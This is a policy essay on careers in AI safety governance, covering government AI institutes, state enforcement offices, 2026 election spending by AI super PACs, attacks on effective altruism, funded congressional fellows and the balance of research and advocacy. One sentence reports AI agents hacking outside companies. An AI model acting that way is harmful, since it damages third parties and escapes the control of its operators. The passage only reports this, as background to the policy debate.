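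According to Hogarth, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had interrupted a doctorate at Cambridge to advise the government. Hogarth recruited more from universities and leading AI companies, including Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the taskforce began testing models within months. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which survived a change of government in 2024 and became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

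The opportunity already existed when Hogarth became chair. The government had promised the money, ChatGPT had made ministers want to discuss AI, and Sunak hoped to make Britain a leader in AI safety. The summit planned for November also gave the taskforce a deadline and a reason to hire quickly. A different chair would probably have built something too, so Hogarth's contribution is what he added beyond that. This depends on how many of the researchers came because he asked them. He had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018 and already knew many of them.

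Rajkumar's part is easier for others to imitate. A doctoral student who can explain frontier AI is not unusual in Cambridge but was apparently unique in a government department, so for a few months the usual worry about replaceability hardly applied. That advantage disappears once the unit has hired dozens of specialists.

The institute can test a model and advise ministers, but it has no legal power to stop a company releasing one. A new unit that licensed American verifiers would have more formal power from its first day. Its first few employees would write the application form, decide what counts as proof of independence, and handle the first awkward case. People who joined two years later would mostly apply existing rules.

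### Joining the state offices that enforce new laws

Carrying out state laws takes people, and the offices that do it are small. Ashkan Soltani, a technologist who had worked for federal regulators, advised Mactaggart on his privacy initiative. In 2020, California's voters approved a second Mactaggart initiative, which created a privacy agency with a budget of at least $10 million a year. The agency's board chose Soltani as its first executive director in 2021, and he had to hire almost all of its staff.

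The agency completed its first set of regulations in March 2023, about nine months after the legal deadline. Soltani left in January 2025, and two months later the agency announced a $632,500 fine against Honda. The fine was small for a carmaker, but it prompted other companies to review how they handled requests about personal data. Soltani was lucky that voters created the agency, but his selection owed less to chance, since few people understood both the technology and the law, and he had helped shape the law.

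AI offices are at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed a job in Sacramento, *Cyber Policy and Strategy Planner*, that involved analysing AI safety incident reports, drafting procedures and working with other agencies to improve reporting. The work is unglamorous, but it influences what the state learns. For example, if the reporting form covers only the incident itself, the office may never find out whether the company had seen the problem in testing.

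Another July listing, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Policy Director*, was for someone to match strong candidates with government AI safety roles and assess whether companies were complying with AI laws. That person could have more influence than any single recruit, provided the candidates would not have found the roles themselves. Both listings show that employers want people for this work, but nobody has done it long enough to find out whether it reduces risk.

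New York will also need people to enforce its RAISE Act, in an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already examines banks and insurers, so a new recruit could learn from colleagues who have dealt with companies reluctant to answer questions.

Someone may get a chance to settle the verifier question in California sooner than in Congress. If SB 813 takes effect, state officials will have to decide by 2028 which organisations to certify, and they will face the same problems with donors, former employees and free computing. Federal officials could later copy a workable definition, but Congress could make that definition irrelevant by overriding state AI laws.

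### Standing for office

Carrick Flynn worked on AI governance at Oxford and CSET before he ran for a new House seat in Oregon in 2022. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Its money came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud the following year. Flynn came second in the Democratic primary with about 18% of the vote. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37%.

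Bad luck explains little of that result. Flynn had never held office and had spent years away from Oregon, while Salinas had a record there. Voters also wondered why a billionaire cared so much about their district. The money made Flynn known quickly, but it gave his opponents something to attack.

Alex Bores was a stronger candidate. He was a former computer engineer who sat in New York's state assembly and had co-written the RAISE Act. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that he had also worked for Palantir, the data analysis company, and said he quit over its work on immigration enforcement. When Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026, Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation and whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out to defeat him. Public First, a network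 with significant backing from Anthropic, supported him.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts support from all the pro-safety groups at $19 million. Lasher was the favourite and was helped by a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him nationally known when he was only a state legislator.

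Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so Bores's supporters were paying for a smaller difference than it appeared. Bores knew more about AI, which might have mattered in drafting a bill. But at the 2018 calculation's rate of $35 million for 120 lobbyists, $15 million would have employed about 50 for a year.

Rogelberg quotes Adam Kovacevich, head of a technology trade group, who thinks the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to fear the consequences of regulating AI without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know it would protect them. It is too early to say which message other legislators took from the spending, but the threat evidently did not change Lasher's platform.

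Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat in November. He led by 55.5% to 44.5% when his opponent, Connie Chan, conceded (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). AI money played a minor part. According to Legis1, a website that covers Congress, Public First Action gave $500,000 to a super PAC that supported Wiener and spent heavily against a rival in the primary.

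Wiener was lucky that Pelosi retired, since seats like hers seldom open. He was ready to run because he had held elected office in San Francisco since 2011. Voters knew him for housing and transport as well as AI, so his victory is better evidence that a long political career helps than that AI safety is popular.

### What AI money bought in November 2026

Reports on the midterms often combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. The two industries' super PACs together spent about $250 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Crypto groups spent $170 million of that, and AI groups spent the other $79 million or so across 68 House and Senate seats. Crypto groups alone funded the most expensive defeat, a $64 million campaign that failed to stop Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

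The table covers the competitive races with AI money that had a result by the morning after the election. The amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and exclude crypto spending in those races.

| Race | AI money | Result for the side it backed |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
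| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Lost the general election |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
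| Colorado 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary; $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Won |

In these nine races, AI groups spent about $7.6 million supporting candidates who lost in November and about $2.5 million on the winning side. Groups that want stronger regulation were on the winning side in Colorado and North Carolina. But Public First, which helped in Colorado, also backed the loser in Alabama, so support for AI safety did not guarantee a win either.

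The losses are weaker evidence of a backlash against AI money than they seem. Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, in a year when Democrats took Congress and won Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina, so they might have lost even without AI money. Voters did show some hostility to the industry itself. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", as Stan reports.

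The industry also avoided most of the contests where its money could have changed the result. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where its candidates were going to win anyway. Such spending doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it can earn a politician's gratitude and improve a group's record of picking winners.

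The three candidates' campaigns suggest that someone thinking of running should start in local or state office. Wiener and Bores both passed laws there before running for Congress, while Flynn tried to skip that stage with $10 million in outside money. Three races are too few to establish a rule, but experienced local politicians have obvious advantages that take years to acquire. If the decisive choices about AI are made by 2028, it is too late for a newcomer to start.

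Working for a candidate is quicker. Campaign aides often follow the winner into office, and Wiener needs a congressional staff by January. As a new member, he may not get a seat on either committee handling the FRONTIER Act. But his 2024 bill would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year, so his office will probably be interested in who is allowed to do such audits.

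## How can policy work backfire?

Most failed attempts to influence policy only waste time, but some leave the cause worse off than if nobody had tried. Kokotajlo and Oprea thought these harms could be as heavy-tailed as the benefits. In politics, a mistake can also hurt people who had no part in it, because officials and voters often judge a whole movement by the few members they have heard of.

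### Becoming one side's cause

80,000 Hours warns that people in government can damage AI safety by tying it to one ideological camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. In September 2026, the Trump administration itself set out to tie AI safety to one camp.

After AI agents hacked outside companies, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, describes the reaction. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He had used the phrase the previous November, when Roytburg (2025) reported his claim that a $1 billion plot explained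 the public's distrust of AI.

The following week, a memo circulated in the White House in which one of Trump's political advisers wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the network's builders, though Amodei has repeatedly denied being a member.

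The administration's stated reason was that caution about AI would let China win the race to develop it. Trump also denies the danger, and told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the robots will not be taking over". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) adds that officials feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market. It also describes attacking effective altruism as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to laws.

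The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, after the attacks had begun. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

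Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after the campaign started, citing a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That poll came too early to show this, because the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, when the attacks were about two days old. Quinnipiac also found that the share of people expecting AI to do them more harm than good, 53%, had hardly changed since March. The polls show that the campaign didn't end public concern, but they can't show whether it slowed or sped up its growth.

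The difference between the parties matters more to someone trying to pass a law. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. That survey predates the September attacks, so AI risk was already becoming a left-wing concern before them. In the later YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

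Suppose a safety bill has the support of 45 Democratic and 15 Republican senators, exactly the 60 votes it needs to end debate. A campaign wins over three more Democrats but makes the bill look so partisan that eight Republicans drop out. The bill now has 55 votes and fails, even though the public may have become more worried about AI.

The best reply is that advocates can't stop opponents from attacking them, and that saying nothing would have left the public less informed. But they can look for allies who don't fit the stereotype. A conservative group called Humans First persuaded more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to ask the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. But effective altruists were involved in the group's origins. The conservative Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that this made some Trump allies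 wonder whether the group was "astroturf", a campaign that hides rich backers behind apparent grassroots support. An alliance across party lines is more likely to survive that accusation if its members know from the start who helped set it up.

### Press investigations of funded fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico on 13 October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of then Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for AI, also had such a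 fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows such placements, but critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, objected that a licensing regime would entrench the few well-funded companies that could cope with it.

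Open Philanthropy answered that it was separate from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowship. The foundation's spokesman, quoted by the right-wing magazine The New American, said that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants to the foundation, before they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

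Horizon defended itself in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It said that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions", that host offices decide what fellows work on, and that it does not screen applicants for their beliefs. It had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. A person close to Horizon said that the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

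This is a good answer to the charge that Horizon gives its fellows orders, but a weaker one to Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. A fellowship about dangerous technology will attract people who already think the technology is dangerous, so the programme can have a political effect without giving anyone orders. Horizon's profile of one fellow mentions her work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Congress may be better off with her there, but the public has an obvious interest in knowing who paid for her work.

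The exposure did not end the programme, but the story has come back whenever AI policy became contentious. A week after the Politico article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) traced most of the new AI think tanks to effective altruist money. In September 2026, the Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

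Some of the later coverage proves much less than it alleges. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, Wang (2026) describes a "premeditated effort" behind an open letter that about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. The article documents some shared funders, but part of its case against Page Hedley, whose group helped to organise the letter, is that he has an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Like the common phrase in Maya's memo, this is weak evidence of coordination, because plenty of people in AI safety have an account whether or not they coordinate anything. The article also says that Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley worked from 2024 to 2025, received money from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund, but Bankman-Fried's companies had collapsed in 2022, before Hedley arrived.

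Industry groups have hidden their sponsors too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, usually without disclosing the payment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, so it isn't neutral either. Its findings make the attacks on effective altruists look selective, but they don't justify hiding who pays a congressional fellow.

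### Ties to the AI industry

The administration accuses effective altruists of trying to hold AI companies back, while other critics think they are too close to the companies to do so. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is also too open to handing the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. On the same website, Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored SB 1047, so this complaint also comes from people who take the danger seriously.

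Effective altruism does have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had links to effective altruism. Émile Torres, one of the movement's harshest critics, expects Anthropic's planned IPO to bring effective altruism billions of dollars (*Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, 2026). *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, also charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

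Suppose a donor intends to give AI safety groups $1 billion in Anthropic shares. A law that paused AI development and halved the share price would cost those groups $500 million. The people who run them would notice this even if the donor never mentioned the law. Campaigners for a pause already complain that effective altruist funders avoid public campaigns for one to protect their influence inside AI companies.

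Defenders can reply that in the July letter, employees of AI companies asked the government to slow down the automation of AI research, which would have slowed their own employers. ControlAI goes further and wants to prohibit the product these companies are trying to build. People who have worked at a leading AI company also know things a regulator needs to know, such as how a company could make a dangerous model look safe in a test.

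The letter is only moderate evidence of independence, because a slowdown that applies to everybody may barely hurt the leading company or may even protect its lead. A better test is whether a group will support a rule that would hurt its backers more than their competitors. Until more groups have faced that choice, Williams's worry is reasonable for organisations that depend on money from AI companies and their investors, but too broad for everyone who shares the movement's ideas.

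### False reassurance and bad rules

80,000 Hours also warns that people in government may suggest that somebody is managing a risk when nobody is. California's SB 53 could create the same false impression, because a voter or senator who hears that a company has published the required safety framework may assume its models are safe, even if the framework is weak.

Whether a weak law is worth passing depends on how it affects the chance of passing a stronger one. Suppose a weak law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 10%, a strong law would cut it by 60%, and the strong law has a 30% chance of passing if the weak one doesn't. Without the weak law, the expected reduction in risk is 18%. If the weak law makes legislators think the job is done and lowers the strong law's chance to 15%, the expected reduction is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 10%, or 17.5%, which is slightly worse than not passing the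 weak law. If the weak law instead gives legislators something to build on and raises that chance to 40%, the expected reduction is 30%.

The little evidence available favours the second story. Illinois required audits just months after California's law took effect, so legislators don't seem to have relaxed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of Americans still thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, though most have probably never heard of SB 53.

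A strong rule can do harm as well. It may stop people from building something useful, such as an AI system that finds new drugs, or shut out small companies, as Raji feared licensing would. It may also address the wrong problem, as American opioid laws did when they concentrated on prescriptions. Congress may take years to correct a bad law, much longer than a think tank needs to correct a bad report. Someone who is unsure about a rule can first propose it as an executive order, which a president can withdraw, but a later president can withdraw a good order just as easily, as Trump did with Biden's.

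Another option is to give a law an expiry date, so that Congress has to look at it again, but this helps only if critics are still organised when the date arrives. Many of the PATRIOT Act's new surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent.

Inaction is also risky. If a dangerous model may appear next year, the decision to wait for a perfect rule is irreversible too.

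### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning group can do harm even when most of its members have good judgement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take an action alone and they disagree about whether it is wise, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

Suppose five people who work on AI policy each get the same confidential draft of a bill. Each could leak it to a journalist in the hope of embarrassing the bill's opponents, but a leak would make the sponsors abandon the bill. Each person judges the idea independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one leaks the draft.

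The five could agree that nobody will act without support from some of the others. This prevents mistakes, but it also blocks good ideas. The table compares the harmful leak with a useful action that each person has a 0.8 probability of correctly approving.

| Approvals needed out of five | Harmful action goes ahead | Useful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
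| 3 | 6% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring three approvals removes most of the danger while stopping few useful actions, whereas requiring all five would stop two thirds of the useful actions. The right number also depends on the stakes, and four may be justified when a mistake would be irreversible.

These figures assume that the five people make their mistakes independently. If they all trained in the same programme and read the same blogs, they may make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the harmful action would go ahead 20% of the time whatever the rule, so consulting the other four wouldn't help. Someone considering a risky step should consult at least one person who doesn't share their outlook, such as a former staffer from the other party.

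The unilateralist's curse applies mainly to leaks, public accusations, lawsuits, ballot initiatives and approaches to politicians. It doesn't apply to most of what governments do, because a bill needs many votes and a regulation needs several signatures. The opposite problem is more common there, and the most pessimistic person blocks a good idea.

Always asking permission would also prevent some valuable actions. The Anthropic researcher whose resignation reportedly helped start the Senate's talks in September might never have left if he had needed approval from four colleagues with shares in the company. People with direct evidence of danger have more reason to act alone than people who only interpret public information differently.

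### When placing people becomes objectionable

The attacks on effective altruism include a serious question about democracy. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), an essay in The Free Press, compares effective altruists to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group who claim special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. Shyam Sankar is a long-time executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the government, so he has a stake in the argument. But someone with no stake could also ask why a few donors should influence who advises the Senate.

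Placing like-minded people in government is not objectionable in itself. Presidents do it with their appointees, and unions, churches and companies encourage their people to take public jobs. A senator who hires an effective altruist because she wants that point of view is choosing her own advisers, as voters elected her to do, and she can ignore the advice she gets and be voted out of office.

Influence becomes objectionable when the people who are supposed to be in charge can no longer judge or refuse it. This happens if a policy fellow hides who pays him, takes instructions from a funder, or passes confidential drafts to friends outside. It can also happen without dishonesty. If the advisers to four senators all come through one programme, the senators may find that their advisers agree and mistake this for four independent opinions. The more people a single network places on one issue,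 the more it owes the public an explanation, even if each placement would be harmless alone.

Public support is only a partial defence. Advocates of safety standards can fairly say that 86% of Americans agree with them, which makes the comparison with Lenin seem strained. But in the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. An adviser who cares mostly about the second danger should say so, instead of presenting it as the public's main concern.

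Disclosure should let a boss or a reporter learn the important facts without an investigation. Before starting, fellows should tell the host office who pays their salary, where that money comes from, which AI companies they have worked for, and what shares they or their close family hold. The programme should publish its donors and placements in one place. Anyone with a direct financial interest in a decision should disclose it and also leave the decision to a colleague.

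Accountability also requires that an elected or properly appointed official make the decision and give reasons in public. An adviser may know far more about AI than the official. That is a good reason to explain the risk as clearly as possible, but it doesn't justify hiding an option in the hope that the official won't think of it.

### Precautions and their costs

80,000 Hours recommends ruling out actions that might do great harm, learning from people with experience, and taking on only projects that match one's abilities. All of this takes time, which is scarce if the important decisions are close. A sensible compromise is to reserve this care for steps that are hard to undo. A two-page memo to a staffer needs little checking, but a public accusation against a company deserves a lawyer's review and a second opinion from outside the movement.

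Refusing money from people with stakes in AI companies would remove one source of suspicion, but might force some of the best-informed organisations to close. Having several unrelated funders is easier and lets an organisation survive if it annoys one of them. Working with both parties also has a drawback, because a coalition that includes Bannon will lose some supporters on the left.

Many people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. Their caution is understandable, since Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at the testing centre because of his ties to Anthropic, and the White House memo shows that applicants could expect little sympathy from some officials. But dropping the label offers limited protection. The memo named Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as part of the network even though she had said of effective altruism in 2025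 that "I don't identify with that terminology".

Suppose Maya has a 30% chance of getting a two-year job if she conceals her background, and a 20% chance if she is open about it. The job is worth 10 points. If a reporter exposes her, the job is worth nothing and the scandal does 5 points of harm to her colleagues. If the risk of exposure is 2% each month, she has about a 62% chance of finishing the two years without being exposed. Concealment is then worth 0.3 × (0.62 × 10 − 0.38 × 5), or about 1.3 points, compared with 2 points for openness. If the total risk of exposure were only 10%, concealment would be worth about 2.6 points and would seem the better choice. Maya should still not deceive her employer, because her boss could not then judge how much to trust her advice.

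Maya can be open without calling herself an effective altruist in every email. Employers don't normally expect applicants to announce their philosophy, and the term can mean anything from someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity to someone whose whole career the movement has paid for. She should volunteer her funders, former employers and financial interests, since these could affect her judgement. If asked whether she is an effective altruist, she should answer truthfully and explain what she means by it. She will lose some jobs as a result, particularly under the present administration, but she may do more good in a state or congressional office that wants to hire her anyway.

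## Should policy research or advocacy be the default career?

A default career is the one a capable person pursues if they have no special reason to do something else. Almost nobody has a plan as unusual as Alastair Mactaggart's ballot initiative, so most people need a default.

Ngo argues in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, his account of the 2018 exchange with Pace, that many people work much better within a system than outside it. Some would do well in an AI safety PhD but couldn't teach themselves to do research from scratch, as the AI researcher Nate Soares did. Others could run an excellent policy research group but not an excellent start-up. Ngo counts himself among the people who work better within a system and wants them to have a "default" path, though he accepts that this will reduce the pressure to be entrepreneurial.

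How much that drawback matters depends on how many entrepreneurs the path deters. In a hypothetical group of 100 capable people, a standard path might lead 80 to do useful ordinary work and one to do something extraordinary. Without the path, only 20 might do useful ordinary work, but three might do something extraordinary because they had to find their own way. The path would then add 60 ordinary careers and lose two extraordinary ones, so it is worth having unless an extraordinary success is worth more than 30 ordinary careers. Pace could easily believe that it is. But nobody has shown that removing the standard path produces more entrepreneurs rather than more people who give up.

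The argument for a default career is weaker in policy than in technical research. Ngo calls the need for a default "pretty undeniable" in technical research and thinks the argument carries over straightforwardly to policy. But a supervisor can give a doctoral student a small problem and check the answer, whereas a policy researcher can publish for years without learning whether any official acted differently. A default in policy can therefore easily send people into work that already has enough people.

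### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group of about ten people that lobbied for AI safety laws. In a 2025 essay series, he argued that the field should employ more advocates than researchers. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

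The count is rough. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, made snap judgements about who worked on AI, and kept the list private. He also left out his own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs because most of the large AI safety donors had refused to fund the centre. Counting them all as advocates would have made the ratio about 3.1 researchers per advocate. Some researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe calculated that if every researcher spent a tenth of their time doing so, half as effectively as professional advocates, there would still be almost three researchers for every advocate.

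He thinks the ratio is wrong because research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. One surveyor can be very useful to 1,000 builders, but a lone carpenter with five surveyors will still finish only a house or two. He ranks work by its distance from the decision: officials who make rules are at level 0, advocates at level 1, people who draft laws at level 2, people who suggest or criticise policies at level 3, and people who write general papers about AI's risks or economic effects at level 4. He wanted most of the field at level 1 and perhaps 10 or 20% at level 2, but found most of the research at levels 3 and 4.

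His conclusion depends on how much good a given percentage increase in each group would do. If 10% more advocates would do as much good as 10% more researchers, then on his count about 6 extra advocates would match 20 extra researchers, so each new advocate would be worth 3.6 new researchers. The existing balance would be right only if a given percentage increase in research did 3.6 times as much good as the same increase in advocacy.

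Research might be the right default if it worked without separate advocates. The CSET staff who went on to help write the chip export controls moved straight from research (level 3) to government (level 0). Their example supports doing research if you plan to enter government, but only weakly supports spending a whole career on papers.

Others agree that advocacy is short of people. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* cites a survey in which AI safety leaders considered it the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. One expert told the charity, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, also put advocacy ahead of both policy research and technical research. His report's summary estimates that work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research,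 but this counts technical research, so it isn't comparable to Green-Lowe's ratio. Dickens partly relied on Green-Lowe's count when he chose what to study, and he says he has no background in policy.

### Ideas that nobody has drafted

Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies, meaning ones that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted or taken to anyone who could adopt them. GovAI had suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity, but as far as he knew, nobody had written a clause that a company could add to its charter. Legal researchers had proposed in 2021 that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on minimum safety standards, but nobody had drafted the letter for the responsible official to sign.

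Drafting a law is useful partly because it raises questions that can be left out of a paper. When Green-Lowe's centre wrote a model law, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed office. The centre talked to people at NIST, the parent agency of the government's testing centre, and learned that NIST did not make binding rules and did not want to enforce any. It concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. The three serious federal bills of December 2026 would all put a regulator in that department, though this doesn't show that their sponsors got the idea from Green-Lowe.

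Green-Lowe accepts the objection that a field should have many more ideas than bills, because most ideas are not worth drafting. He doesn't mind if people propose five or ten times as many ideas as they draft, but he objects to spending five or ten times as long on proposing ideas as on drafting them, because he thinks proposing should be quick.

He wanted donors to double or triple the budgets of existing advocacy groups, but he asks less of researchers. He says a researcher who has worked on a paper for four weeks should spend another eight hours getting it to someone with authority. DellaVigna and colleagues' study of American cities supports this advice, since good results barely raised the chance that a city would adopt a change.

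Green-Lowe later moved to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS's profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*, describes him as a research manager who particularly enjoys helping people increase the impact of their policy research. His move is consistent with what he told researchers to do, but it is also a warning that a few donors can end a job in advocacy.

### Does anyone know what to advocate?

*A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, written in 2021 by Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, reported "very little consensus" about which intermediate goals, such as particular laws or agreements, would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing these goals with other veterans of the field. They disagreed even about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk, and he thought there might be less agreement than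 a few years earlier.

Given such uncertainty, Muehlhauser suggested that people build skills and credibility for a later "crunch time", which he guessed would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He did not think research would quickly settle which goals to pursue, because several people, including him, had tried without making the answer much clearer. Although such research is often treated as an entry-level job, he advised most people to study widely, talk to veterans, and work in a government or a top AI company before attempting it.

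People in the field then tried to find out where they agreed. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) asked 229 people about 53 possible goals in late 2022 and got 107 responses. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed and listed 12 goals that he tentatively thought would make good outcomes from AI more likely.

The state safety laws passed since then suggest that agreement has grown most on letting outsiders see what AI companies are doing. There is much less agreement on pausing development, on export controls, or on who should be allowed to check the companies.

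Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that the remaining uncertainty did not justify delay. He thought it was clearly better to require companies to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. He also argued that even a law that later became obsolete would protect people in the meantime. Dickens adds that legislators can improve a weak law. After a brief look at historical cases, his impression was that weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than it prevents it.

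Whether more research is worth the wait depends on how confident advocates already are that they have picked a good law. Say a good law does 10 points of good and a bad one does 10 points of harm. If advocates are 60% confident, passing the law is worth 2 points on average. Research that raised their confidence to 80% would triple this to 6, so it would be more valuable than doubling the chance of passage. If they are already 90% confident, passing the law is worth 8 points, and research that raised their confidence to 95% would add only 1, so doubling the chance of passage would be far more valuable.

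On these numbers, research should come first on questions such as a global pause, where informed people still disagree about whether and how it could work. For disclosure rules, more drafting and persuasion would probably help more than another general paper. But whether a disclosure law works can depend on how it defines who counts as independent, so somebody still has to do level 3 work on the details.

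### Credibility and clumsy advocates

80,000 Hours says that experience at a think tank, a university or a leading AI company makes an advocate more credible. Green-Lowe accepts that research can bring credibility and contacts, but doesn't think this outweighs the benefit of one more person talking to politicians. Many politicians lacked basic facts. In December 2024, he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers' staff.

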